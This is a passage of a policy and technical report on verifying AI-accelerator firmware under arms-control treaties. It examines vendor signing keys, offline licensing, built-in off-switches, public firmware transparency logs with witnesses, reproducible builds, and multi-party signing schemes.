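The same reasoning counts against giving firmware keys to more governments, at least if each could use its key alone. But it also applies to the key NVIDIA already has, which can approve any firmware for a whole generation of GPUs and is therefore the kind of single point of failure the statement condemns.

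The threat of lost sales restrains a vendor only if customers would find out about the abuse and could buy elsewhere. A state that export controls already bar from buying the vendor's best chips has little business to withdraw.

### What vendors do to keep firmware sound

NVIDIA has an incident response team that receives and investigates reports of flaws and coordinates repairs. Under its published policy, NVIDIA rates flaws from 0 to 10 on a standard severity scale, announces those rated 4.0 or higher in a security bulletin and puts the rest in the release notes.

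A March 2025 alert from the UAE Cyber Security Council covered two flaws in Hopper boards with eight GPUs. One, rated 8.1, let someone with control of the server's management controller take over the board's own management controller. The other, rated 6.8, was in the VBIOS and could let a customer disable a rented GPU. NVIDIA fixed both in firmware version 1.6.0. Nobody else could have supplied the VBIOS fix without the signing key. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) describes three similar flaws in a management controller on AMD's MI300X accelerator that could have stopped the device from working or corrupted data.

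It is less clear that vendors always fix flaws quickly. AMD's *Security is a Priority* lists a May 2026 bulletin on its graphics products that covers 21 flaws, two of them with identifiers from 2021. AMD may have known about those two for almost five years, though companies sometimes reserve identifiers before they find a flaw. NVIDIA does not guarantee to fix every flaw, and it does not share the findings of its internal security tests.

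AMD and NVIDIA also pay outsiders for finding flaws. AMD's public programme offers $500 to $30,000 per flaw, according to TechRadar's *AMD launches bug bounty program with some seriously big rewards*. NVIDIA sets payments case by case and forbids researchers from publishing their findings without its written permission. A treaty inspector might therefore rely on a chip's reports when NVIDIA, and perhaps its home government, already knows how to falsify them.

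Outside reviews give an inspector more information. Many data-centre operators hire experts to audit the firmware they buy, but they usually keep the results private. In 2023, Microsoft and Google worked with the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, to launch OCP SAFE, a review scheme that publishes short reports. Microsoft's Bryankel (2023), in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, named AMD as one of the first companies to prototype such a report, for the MI300X.

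The security firm NCC Group carries out these reviews, and its staff describe the process in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025). The vendor provides internal design documents, and the reviewers work out which attacks matter. Depending on the agreed scope, they look for flaws in individual components, in how components interact, and in the protection against physical attack. In one device, they found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new protected environment, so an attacker could use one to attack the other. The vendor then makes repairs, and the reviewers test again. For later releases, the reviewers concentrate on what has changed.

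The review has no pass or fail result, and the reviewers publish nothing unless the vendor asks them to. A treaty would need stricter terms. The inspecting state would want to choose the reviewers, or at least approve them, and to see the full findings. If the review covered a specific firmware file, inspectors could compare that file's hash with the one in an attestation report.

A vendor can open security firmware to inspection without giving up its signing key, as AMD has done with its EPYC server processors, although these aren't AI accelerators. AMD gave Google's researchers access to source code, and their joint work led to fixes for 19 flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Google Partner in Unprecedented, EPYC Cybersecurity Effort*. AMD (2023) later published source code for the technology that protects virtual machines on these processors.

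NVIDIA also tries to rule out some flaws before release. In 2019 it began writing selected firmware in SPARK, a programming language with tools that can mathematically prove certain properties of a program. This firmware includes parts of the boot ROMs and the code that authenticates the GPU's firmware image, according to *NVIDIA*, a case study by AdaCore, which supplies the tools. The number of NVIDIA developers trained in SPARK rose from five at the end of 2018 to more than fifty by mid-2022.

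The proofs usually show that a program has no run-time errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Attackers often exploit such errors to take control of a device. One NVIDIA manager estimated that about 70% of common vulnerabilities can't occur in SPARK. For some critical code, NVIDIA also proves that the program does exactly what its specification requires.

SPARK proofs are good evidence against accidental errors in the code they cover, but much weaker evidence against a dishonest vendor. NVIDIA writes the specification, so a program that leaks a key exactly as specified would still pass verification. The proofs also cover only part of the code. Each NVIDIA chipset has 10 to 40 small control processors, and AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025) describes proofs for selected modules only. Where SPARK code calls code in another language, engineers still have to test what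 that code does.

### Offline licensing

Some proposals for governing AI chips would use the vendor's key to add new restrictions. In offline licensing, a chip stops computing unless its owner regularly gives it a new licence, a small file signed by a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) develops a version that could be installed on chips through a firmware update.

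1. The vendor adds a licence check and the regulator's public key to its firmware, then signs the result. Secure boot blocks any copy that the owner has altered.
2. The owner installs the update and raises the rollback counter, which Petrie calls a ratchet, so that the chip refuses older firmware without the check. Ideally, an attestation report then proves to the regulator that the counter has risen.
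3. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence in its memory. Each licence has a number, names one chip and allows a certain number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵, or about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.
4. The chip checks the regulator's signature, its own identity, and whether the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It also rejects an impossible allowance, such as a negative number. Without a valid licence, it refuses to compute and asks for one.
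5. If the licence is valid, the chip records its number and starts work, reducing the allowance as it goes. At zero, it halts and looks for another licence.

The chip needs no internet connection. The owner could email a list of chip identities to the regulator and carry the licences into the data centre on a storage device.

The record of used licences is a weak point, because an owner who can restore an earlier copy of it can reuse one licence indefinitely. Petrie suggests recording licences in spare fuses, but a chip might have only tens or hundreds left, so each licence would have to last longer. Restarts would then waste more, since the basic design discards the unused part of a licence when the power goes off. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number at each start and wait for the regulator to sign an authorisation that includes it.

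Petrie chose firmware because it can be developed and deployed quickly. A proof of concept might take three months and a more robust version six, with deployment possible within a year. Purpose-built hardware would take two to four years and do nothing for chips already sold. Petrie quotes the product brief for one version of the H100, which attributes firmware authentication, rollback protection and key revocation to the external root-of-trust controller, so the main features needed seem to exist already. For chips already in use, governments could require the update by law or make it a condition of buying more chips. Vendors could also make it a condition of the warranty.

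Petrie would give licensing decisions to a regulator, since a vendor might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity. Several regulators could share the power, for example by requiring two-thirds of them to sign each licence. But the firmware would contain their public keys, so the vendor could override all the regulators by signing a version with different keys or no licence check. As Petrie acknowledges, a thief with the vendor's key or a dishonest employee could defeat the scheme in the same way.

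### Off-switches built into the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design that moves the licence check from firmware into the chip's circuits. The firmware version relies on a few components, and an attacker with the right equipment might get past all its protections by defeating one of them. The 2025 design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each performs an essential operation, such as adding numbers or directing data, only while it has a valid licence.

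Each block generates its own random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so old licences cannot be reused. A block's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

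In this design, the factory would build the licensing public keys permanently into the chip's circuits, so the vendor couldn't replace them with a firmware update. Petrie mentions the members of an international agreement as possible licensors and suggests requiring several independent parties to approve a chip's use. Rival states could then share control over whether chips run, even if the vendor still signed the firmware.

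They would still have to trust the circuits, or check the design and take apart a sample of finished chips. A fault in the blocks could disable legitimate chips, and a firmware update might not repair it. Losing every copy of the licensing keys would disable the chips for good. The blocks also don't make the chip's attestation reports more reliable. Petrie suggests that future versions could keep a signed record of the computations they allow, but the paper doesn't give a design.

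### Export rules delivered by software update

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has proposed using firmware to enforce a wider range of rules. Its *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes that every high-performance data-centre chip have a security module that stops it from working unless its firmware is up to date. Where the rules require it, the chip would also need an operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The US government could then change its export rules and have chips abroad updated to match through a software update.

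CNAS would start with firmware updates for chips exported to places where smuggling is likely. Later chips would reveal tampering, and eventually chips would resist it. CNAS estimated that leading firms could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes one possible rule, a limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which would make it harder to train a large model. The exporter could adjust the limit as training methods changed.

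CNAS sees compulsory updates as an advantage because they would stop owners from using firmware with known flaws. But a foreign state would lose its main protection against the vendor, which is the ability to refuse an update.

NVIDIA publicly insists on user consent and opposes kill switches, which is also hard to reconcile with this plan. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, is more modest than this plan and would require checks on where chips are. Even so, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". One of the bill's sponsors said NVIDIA representatives had privately told him the requirements could be implemented, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

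### Binding the vendor's own side

These proposals would let a vendor and its home government restrict chips in other countries, but a treaty has to restrict both sides. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit AI training. An American regulator could withhold licences from NVIDIA chips in China, but China would have no such power over NVIDIA chips in Texas, where the vendor, the owner and the regulator would all be American. Current commercial controls also target chips abroad. NVIDIA now requires cloud operators outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification software (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

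Giving China a share in the licensing key would help only if the licence check stayed in the firmware. If the American government wanted to cheat, it could ask NVIDIA to sign a version without the check for use at home. Chinese inspectors couldn't be sure that the attestation reports would reveal the change. The United States would have the same problem with Huawei's chips in China. Vendor signing is therefore least reassuring for chips that a country both makes and uses, and these could be a large share of the chips its rival most wants to inspect.

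A supporter of vendor signing could reply that a treaty has to begin with the chips that exist. CNAS and Petrie argue similarly for export controls that firmware can provide some protection now, while better hardware will take years to design and longer to replace the chips already in data centres. CNAS also lists international agreements as a later use of its proposal. NVIDIA chips already produce attestation reports, and an update could add licensing. These features might be enough for a first agreement with modest limits, especially if inspectors could also visit data centres and commission their own firmware reviews.

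The reply is reasonable, but it means accepting that the chips' reports alone would not be enough to catch a government cheating with its own vendor's help. The other side would have to rely on evidence from outside the chip. The reply also makes vendor signing a temporary arrangement, and the vendors who benefit from it would have to build the new chips needed to replace it. On chips already sold, the vendor would have to sign any update that gave other parties a say, and it is not publicly known whether the hardware could make such a change permanent.

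## The case for a public log of every firmware release

A vendor that misuses its signing key does the most damage when nobody finds out. Supporters of public logging would therefore let the vendor keep the key, so it can still repair flaws quickly, but require it to list every release in a log that customers, researchers and rival governments can read. The list would have to include special firmware made for a single data centre. If the vendor left that firmware off, an inspector who found it on a chip would know that something was wrong.

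A transparency log uses hashes and signatures to let readers detect whether its owner has edited old entries or shown different visitors different versions. An ordinary web page would make a poor list of firmware releases because it lacks these checks. Website certificates already go into transparency logs, and Google's software logs follow the same model, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### How the log works

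Each entry would describe one firmware release, giving the product, the version number and the hash of the file, with the vendor's signature over all three. The log's operator would arrange the entries in a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of them into a single hash.

Take a log with four entries. The operator hashes each entry to get *h*₁ to *h*₄, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left:

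*a* = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *b* = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄), *R*₄ = *H*(*a*, *b*).

*R*₄ is the root. Changing one bit of any entry changes that entry's hash, the hash of its pair and the root. The operator signs a short statement, called a checkpoint or signed tree head, that gives the number of entries and the root. A reader who has a checkpoint can ask the operator for two kinds of proof.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular release is in the log. For the third entry, the operator sends *h*₄ and *a*. The reader hashes its own copy of the entry to get *h*₃, computes *b* and then the root, and compares the result with the signed root. An operator who had left the entry out could fake the proof only by finding different data with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do.

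The proof is short because doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. It needs two hashes for a log of four releases and 20 for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰). Twenty hashes of 32 bytes each take up 640 bytes, so a vendor can easily pack the proof into the same file as the firmware.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the reader saved *R*₄ last month and the log now has eight entries. If nobody has touched the first four, the new root is

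*R*₈ = *H*(*R*₄, *c*),

where *c* is the combined hash of entries five to eight. The operator sends *c*, and the reader combines it with the saved *R*₄. If the operator had deleted or altered an old entry, the result would not match the new signed root. The proof takes a few more hashes when the sizes are not powers of two, but for a log of 1,048,576 entries it never needs more than 21.

Neither proof shows whether a release is legitimate. To check that, somebody has to run a monitor, a program that downloads every new entry. The vendor's own monitor would look for releases the vendor didn't make, which would mean that someone else had used its key. A rival government's monitor would look for two different files with the same version number, or firmware made for a single customer. It would also fetch each new file for analysts to examine.

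### Split views and witnesses

Each of these checks covers only the version of the log that one reader sees, so a dishonest operator can pass them all while keeping two versions. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and the operator wants to hide a release. It shows some chips a version in which entry 1,001 is the secret release, and shows the monitors one in which entry 1,001 is a routine update. Both versions have valid signatures and valid proofs of inclusion and growth. Engineers call this a split view, and Apple's rules forbid it in the certificate logs that its devices accept.

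An operator that shows two groups of readers different versions of the log can never merge those versions, because no consistency proof connects them. If anyone compares the two checkpoints for the same log size, the operator's signatures on different roots prove that it cheated. But the operator may be able to stop the two groups from comparing checkpoints, especially if one group is a set of chips in a closed data centre.

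Witnesses make the comparison routine. Each witness keeps the last checkpoint it signed. When the operator presents a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof and countersigns only if the new log extends the old one. Readers accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have countersigned it. A witness doesn't need to read the entries or store the log, so a very small computer can act as one.

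The more countersignatures readers require, the more witnesses would have to cheat. An honest witness signs at most one of two conflicting versions, so with *N* witnesses and *k* required countersignatures, the operator needs at least 2*k* − *N* dishonest witnesses to get both versions accepted. With seven witnesses and a threshold of five, the operator needs three, so an agreement would have to prevent either side from controlling three of the seven. If two rival states each supplied one witness and both signatures were required, the rivals would have to conspire, but either state could halt the log by withholding its signature.

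The Armored Witness, which grew out of Google's work on transparency logs, is a small computer built only to act as a witness. It runs open-source witness software on a USB armory, a security-focused computer about the size of a memory stick. The project also logs the device's firmware, so the people who look after these devices can check what they are running. A device this simple would suit rival states because each could examine it before relying on it.

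### Google's firmware prototype

Google's *Firmware Transparency* (2025) is a public demonstration of a device that runs only logged firmware. The vendor submits the firmware and a signed description of it to the log, waits for the log's operator to include them, and packs the inclusion proof into the update. The installation program checks this proof and a consistency proof from the last checkpoint the device received. The device checks the inclusion proof again every time it starts.

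The demonstration then follows an attacker through four attempts.

1. The attacker overwrites the firmware on the device. Its hash no longer matches the description, and the device refuses to start.
2. The attacker puts the new hash into the description. This breaks the vendor's signature.
3. The attacker steals the vendor's key and signs the altered description. The signature is now valid, but there is no inclusion proof to go with it. Google notes that this theft would succeed against ordinary firmware signing.
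4. The attacker adds the malicious firmware to the log. The device would now accept it, but the monitor reports the new entry at once.

In the last step, the monitor detects the malware because the file contains the word "H4x0r3d". Real malware would be much harder to spot. Even so, a vendor watching the log would see a release it hadn't made, and the attack would leave a public copy of the malware instead of staying secret.

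The threat model in Google's *Firmware Transparency demo design* includes attackers who coerce the vendor's employees or have full control of the signing key. A treaty partner would have similar worries, and Google lists governments among the parties who might check the log. In each signed description of a firmware file, the vendor also claims that the file is the only one for that device and version number. A monitor can test this claim automatically, which would make it harder to secretly give one customer a different file under an existing version number.

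The prototype runs on a simulated device and on a USB armory. Its witness is optional. A new device has no earlier checkpoint to compare with, so the user has to override the check for the first installation.

### Logs for phones and private AI services

Google has kept a public log of software builds for its Pixel phones since October 2021, according to The Hacker News. The log covers the Pixel 6 and later models. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* explains that each entry contains a readable name for the build and a hash of the data the phone uses to verify its software at start-up. Owners can extract the name and hash from a software image and look them up in the log, and outside parties can check that existing entries are never changed or removed. Google adds entries in a separate process from signing, so someone who stole the signing key would still have to get an entry into the log.

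In 2026 Google extended the idea to its own Android apps and to parts of the operating system that it updates separately. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent". Every production release of these apps from May 1 onward is supposed to have an entry, so that anyone can detect a one-off version. But this works only if someone checks the log. Few phone owners will, though a handful of researchers may be enough to catch a bad release that Google sent to everyone. A version sent to one person is much less likely to reach a researcher.

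Apple makes the check automatic. Its Private Cloud Compute servers handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, and Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the phone verifies the servers. Apple publishes the hashes of all the code on the servers in a public log. Before sending a request, the phone examines each server's attestation report and encrypts the request so that only servers whose hashes match a release in the log can read it.

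Apple also publishes the software itself, within 90 days of logging it or once the relevant update is available, whichever comes first. This includes unencrypted copies of the start-up program and the security processor's firmware, and it also publishes source code for some of the most sensitive parts. Outsiders can use the tools in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* to check the log's consistency, download a release and run it on a Mac.

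The log doesn't cover the circuits underneath, so Apple checks those separately. It photographs the components at high resolution before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre. In Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), Ernst & Young examines the controls on preparing these servers for service.

### What exists for AI accelerators

As of late 2026, neither NVIDIA nor AMD appears to have a public transparency log for accelerator firmware. NVIDIA's nearest equivalent is its service for reference values. The IETF page on it shows entries for network adapters and switches as well as GPUs, but the service only lists and returns files. It offers no proof that the list has only grown, and no witness countersigns it. NVIDIA could therefore, in principle, show different users different values, which is the problem witnesses are meant to solve.

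LVFS, a public repository that distributes firmware for many kinds of computer hardware, scans uploads and can publish the checksums that a device should report. But LVFS's *Claims*, which lists what the repository records about each file, does not mention a Merkle tree or witnesses either.

The closest approaches come from companies that run private AI services on accelerators. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) announces that some of Apple's requests will now run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) identifies these as Blackwell GPUs. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) covers a service that summarises users' messages. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service on Google's own chips.

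| Service | Accelerator | What the public log covers | How the service checks accelerator firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute at Google | NVIDIA Blackwell | All software, with firmware in scope; Apple does not name NVIDIA's firmware files | Not described in Apple's announcement |
| Meta's Private Processing | NVIDIA H100 | Meta's programs, AI models, prompts, revocation lists and approved host machines | Against NVIDIA's reference values |
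| Google's Private AI Compute | Google TPU | Google's application programs | Against Google's internal reference values |

Apple's plan goes furthest. Apple promises to publish all binaries, the finished programs that its machines run, and says every component "from firmware through the host and guest OS stacks" is subject to public verification. If that includes the firmware inside the GPU, Apple would be logging NVIDIA's firmware releases. Apple was still phasing in the protections over the summer of 2026 and promised more technical details later that year.

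Apple also keeps an append-only list of the machines in the service, and a treaty could establish a similar list of each registered chip's public identity key. For components that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. This would reassure a foreign government less than it might an iPhone owner, because the companies Apple names as suppliers of the security hardware, NVIDIA, Intel and Google, are all American.

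Meta's log is much simpler. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs it and signs a timestamped record of each release, and WhatsApp won't connect to software without such a signature. But the log has no Merkle tree, as Meta acknowledges in a footnote. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the service before launch and listed the log's reliance on "a centralized honest party" among its findings. A treaty couldn't depend on an American company's word that it had shown everyone the same list.

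Meta's log has no separate category for GPU firmware, but it covers the firmware indirectly. Meta writes the permitted VBIOS versions into the program that checks the GPU, and that program is part of the logged software, so permitting another version would change a logged hash. However, NVIDIA supplies the hash for each version. If NVIDIA issued a second set of reference values under an old version number, Meta's log would presumably not record it.

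Google's arrangement gives outsiders the least information about firmware. Google publishes hashes of the application programs before they handle any requests, but its own internal systems check the machine running them. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the cryptography of the log. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

A treaty body could start a log without waiting for the vendors. It could download NVIDIA's reference values every day, enter them in its own Merkle log and have witnesses from several countries countersign it. This would expose any later change or deletion, but it would miss firmware that NVIDIA signed but never listed.

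### Reading what is in the log

A log entry shows that a release exists, but not that it is harmless or that anyone has looked at it. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* makes the same point, but argues that a log still stops an operator from deploying a malicious build and hiding it.

Even well-logged software can have serious flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher named Drinor earned $150,000 for finding one in Private Cloud Compute, two years after Apple introduced the service. It was a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. Apple's openness probably helped Drinor find it, but the case also shows that a flaw can go unreported for a long time in software that anyone is invited to inspect.

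Accelerator firmware is much harder to inspect. Much of it is available only as binary files, which analysts can study only slowly and with a high risk of missing something. NVIDIA also encrypts some of these files. A log of encrypted files would let an inspector count the releases and compare their hashes, but not look for hidden functions.

Source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, is easier to review than compiled firmware. But inspectors also need to know that the firmware on the chip was built from the source they reviewed, because a vendor could show them clean code and ship something else.

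A reproducible build closes this gap. The vendor sets up the build process so that the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same file, down to the last bit. An inspector can then:

1. take the source code and the list of tools from the vendor;
2. review the code for hidden functions and flaws;
3. build the firmware on its own computers;
4. hash the result and compare it with the entry in the log;
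5. check that chips report the same hash.

For accelerators, the last step may need extra help from the vendor, because the hash a chip reports may cover the file before or after decryption and may or may not include the signature. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the developer also asked how to reproduce the measurements without querying the GPU. The reply lists what the GPU measures but doesn't explain how to calculate the values.

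Reproducible builds already work for some security-critical software. *Transparency has value*, a blog post by deeglaze, cites the start-up firmware for Amazon's virtual machines, the service the messaging app Signal uses to find a user's contacts, and the small start-up program of Google's Project Oak. Signal puts the expected hash in the name of each release, so anyone can compare it with the hash the server reports.

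Deeglaze doubts that large projects can keep their builds reproducible for years. Every compiler or library update can introduce small differences, such as a changed file order, and many outside dependencies already aren't reproducible. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta has made progress but still finds full reproducibility difficult. The auditors had rated the lack of reproducibility a high-severity problem because it hindered outside review.

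As an alternative, deeglaze proposes running the build on an attested machine. The machine would sign a statement that a particular set of tools turned this source into this binary, so nobody would have to repeat the build. For a treaty this is rather circular, because the inspector would be relying on one vendor's attestation to decide whether to trust another's. Rival governments would do better to insist on reproducible builds for a small amount of firmware, such as the code that measures and reports on the rest.

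Vendors will resist publishing this code, but inspectors don't need it to be public. AMD let Google's researchers read source code for its server processors without publishing all of it, and a treaty could give a few inspectors similar access in a secure room. The inspectors could publish a signed statement that they had rebuilt a particular release and got the same hash as the one in the log. Everyone else would have to trust those inspectors, which is easier if each side has its own inspectors.

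Even with complete source access, an inspector can't verify what the chip never measures. Trail of Bits found that the WhatsApp service loaded a settings file after the hardware had taken its measurements. Someone inside Meta could have used this file to load malicious code, and the attestation report would still have matched the log. The auditors found a similar gap in the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. Meta fixed both before launch. NCC Group (2025), which also reviewed the service, concluded that full transparency would require every file to be open-source and covered by attestation. An inspector would face the same kind of gap with GPU settings that the chip doesn't measure.

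### Who refuses unlogged firmware

Today's GPUs run signed firmware whether or not it is in a log. A log restricts the vendor only if the chip blocks unlogged firmware or whoever relies on the chip's report rejects that firmware.

An inspector can reject the report without new hardware. The inspector requests an attestation report from each GPU and looks up every firmware hash in the log. A hash that isn't in the log counts as a violation until the owner and vendor explain it. The inspector would also need to enforce a minimum version, because old releases with known flaws stay in the log permanently. In the earlier example with five releases, the flawed release 8 would still have a valid inclusion proof.

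Apple's phones run a similar check, and if a server fails it, the phone doesn't send the request and the user's data stays safe. A treaty inspector has nothing comparable to withhold from a chip that is already in its owner's data centre. The chip can carry on computing after failing the check, and the inspector can only report the failure and hope that the treaty provides for a response.

The inspector also depends on the chip reporting its firmware accurately. If altered FSP or SEC2 firmware on an H100 could report the hash of a different release, the inspector would find that hash in the log and approve the chip. The log only forces the vendor either to leave such firmware out of it or to risk someone analysing it.

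If the chip itself checked the log, it would stop unlogged firmware from running. The vendor could add this check to existing GPUs in an update, but it could later sign a version without the check, so Google's design document recommends putting it in the boot ROM, or somewhere equally secure, in real products. For accelerators, that would require new chips. The log's public key would be fixed at the factory, perhaps along with the witnesses' keys, so that the device would require their signatures before installing anything.

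### Deterrence and later proof

Supporters of logging can accept most of these objections and still argue that a permanent record makes it riskier for a vendor to hide a function in its firmware. If the vendor doesn't log the firmware, an inspector could see its hash and find that it is missing from the log. If the vendor does log it, an analyst could find the hidden function, either now or in ten years' time, when tools for analysing binaries will be better. Google makes a similar argument for its Pixel log, which it expects to discourage attackers because a compromised image would have to appear in public.

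The record would also be useful in a dispute. The vendor's signature shows that the holder of its key approved the file, and the witnesses' signatures show that the file was in the log by a certain date. The vendor couldn't later replace the file with a harmless one. A government that found a hidden function could hand the logged file to experts in neutral countries, who could confirm the finding without trusting the government's account of where the file came from.

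Proof is harder to obtain for firmware that never entered the log. Google promises that if one of its signed Android apps is missing from the log, it did not intend to release that app. It lists stolen keys, insider attacks and internal test versions among the possible explanations. A chip vendor accused of cheating could offer the same explanations, and some of them might be true. A treaty could deal with this by holding the vendor's home government responsible for any signed but unlogged firmware running in a declared data centre, whatever the reason. Someone would also have to decide such cases. Google's prototype has no arbiter, and its design document mentions only damage to the vendor's reputation and possible legal action.

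Delays in publishing weaken deterrence too. Apple can wait up to 90 days before it releases a logged image, and Meta may wait about as long if the image contains security fixes that other companies haven't yet announced. The delay gives users time to install a fix before attackers can study it. But a state could finish a large training run in 90 days, so vendors would need to give treaty inspectors the files confidentially on the day they log them.

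Deeglaze goes further, proposing that cloud companies announce new firmware, with its source code and hash, well before they install it. Auditors could then find a fault before it reached any customer. This suits routine updates but not emergencies. In 2023, for example, attackers began using malware called BlackLotus against computers' start-up software, and machines with vulnerable firmware needed a quick repair. A treaty could allow shorter notice for emergency releases, but a vendor planning to cheat would then have a reason to call its release an emergency.

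Deterrence works best on companies that expect to sell chips for decades and governments that want the agreement to last. It protects much less against a government that plans to break the agreement within a few months and doesn't mind the evidence coming out afterwards.

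## The case for requiring several signatures

A public log can expose a bad firmware release, but often only after chips could already have run it. Some researchers would rather block such releases beforehand by requiring several independent parties to sign treaty firmware before it can run. The vendor would still write the firmware and propose updates, but neither the vendor nor its home government could deploy an update alone.

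*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, openly designed chip called a guarantee processor, which monitors what goes in and out. The guarantee processor's firmware would contain the treaty's rules, so whoever controls its updates would also control the rules. The paper leaves open who that should be, and the options range from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. The same choice arises for ordinary GPU firmware.

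### Separate signatures or one shared key

The most direct method is to give each party its own key and have the chip count signatures. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give pseudocode for this. The chip stores a list of *n* public keys and a threshold *k*. When an update arrives, the chip:

1. hashes the file;
2. goes through the attached signatures, skipping any signer who is not on the list or whose signature it has already counted;
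3. checks each remaining signature with that signer's public key;
4. accepts the update once it has *k* valid signatures.

Without the check for repeated signers, one party could sign *k* times. The check compares signers' names, not their keys, so the parties would also have to make sure that nobody is listed under two names.

An update can replace the list of signers, so under a 3-of-5 rule, three parties could approve an update that removes the other two. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different updates, such as a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within an agreed range. Changes to the list of signers should presumably need the highest threshold.

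The other method is threshold signing, in which the parties hold shares of a single private key. It is easiest to follow with RSA, the scheme that the H100 uses. An RSA public key consists of a large number *N* and an exponent *e*, and the private key is another exponent, *d*. The signer turns the file's hash into a number *x* and computes

*s* = *x*ᵈ mod *N*,

where "mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. Anyone can check that *s*ᵉ mod *N* gives *x* again. Now suppose that state A holds a number *a* and state B a number *b*, with *a* + *b* = *d*. Each raises *x* to the power of its own share, and they multiply the results:

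*x*ᵃ · *x*ᵇ = *x*ᵃ⁺ᵇ = *x*ᵈ (mod *N*).

With toy numbers, let *N* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7 and *x* = 5. The ordinary signature is 5⁷ mod 33, which is 14. If A's share of *d* is 2 and B's is 5, A computes 25 and B computes 23. Their product is 575, which also leaves 14 when divided by 33, so the two states have produced the same signature without showing each other their shares.

The usual tool for *k*-of-*n* rules such as 3-of-5 is Adi Shamir's secret sharing, published in 1979. The key becomes one coefficient of a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, and each party gets one point on the curve. Any *k* points determine the curve, but *k* − 1 points reveal nothing about the key. In 1997, Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin showed how several parties can generate an RSA key that none of them ever holds whole. In 2000, Victor Shoup showed how to produce RSA signatures from Shamir shares without reassembling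 the key. Comparable protocols exist for the elliptic-curve signatures that some Blackwell chips appear to use.

A chip needs no new code to check a threshold signature, because it is one ordinary signature under one ordinary public key. For the same reason, the signature doesn't reveal who took part. With separate signatures, a government that found a harmful function could show which other governments had approved it. Another weakness of threshold signing is that if *k* parties pool their shares even once, each can keep a copy of the whole key and sign alone from then on.

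Neither method makes it easy for a party to prove that it did not sign something. Petrie and Aarne think such proof would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the party's key.

### Chips already sold

NVIDIA could split its existing firmware key into shares, and every H100 would accept the joint signatures without any change to the chip. But NVIDIA has held the whole key for years and cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. It could also have signed a few releases before the handover, given them high version numbers and withheld them. Those releases would have valid signatures, and a rival would learn of them only if an unfamiliar hash appeared in an attestation report.

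A new key that the parties generated together would avoid both problems. The chip would have to accept the new key and reject the old one. NVIDIA has not said publicly whether its data-centre GPUs can do that.

NVIDIA could instead issue an update that makes GSP-FMC require several signatures on GSP-RM. Like a licence check in firmware, this would bind the chip's owner but not NVIDIA, which could sign a version without the requirement. To bind NVIDIA as well, read-only code has to count the signatures, and the parties' public keys, or a hash of them, have to be stored in fuses.

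| Arrangement | Chips already sold? | How the vendor could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the vendor's existing key | Yes | Keep a copy, or use releases it signed earlier |
| A new, jointly generated key | Only if the chip can replace its accepted key | Use the old key, if the chip still accepts it |
| Several signatures, checked by updatable firmware | Yes, after an update | Sign a version without the check |
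| Several signatures, checked by the boot ROM | No | Alter the circuits of new chips |

New chips would take years to matter. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding new hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Using data from the research institute Epoch AI, they estimate that the new generation would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old one in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work.

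They also consider adding guarantee processors to existing accelerators, for instance by replacing the network card. The new card could require joint signatures from the start. The GPU behind it would still run vendor-signed firmware, so the GPU's attestation reports would be no more trustworthy than before.

### The update rules for flexible guarantees

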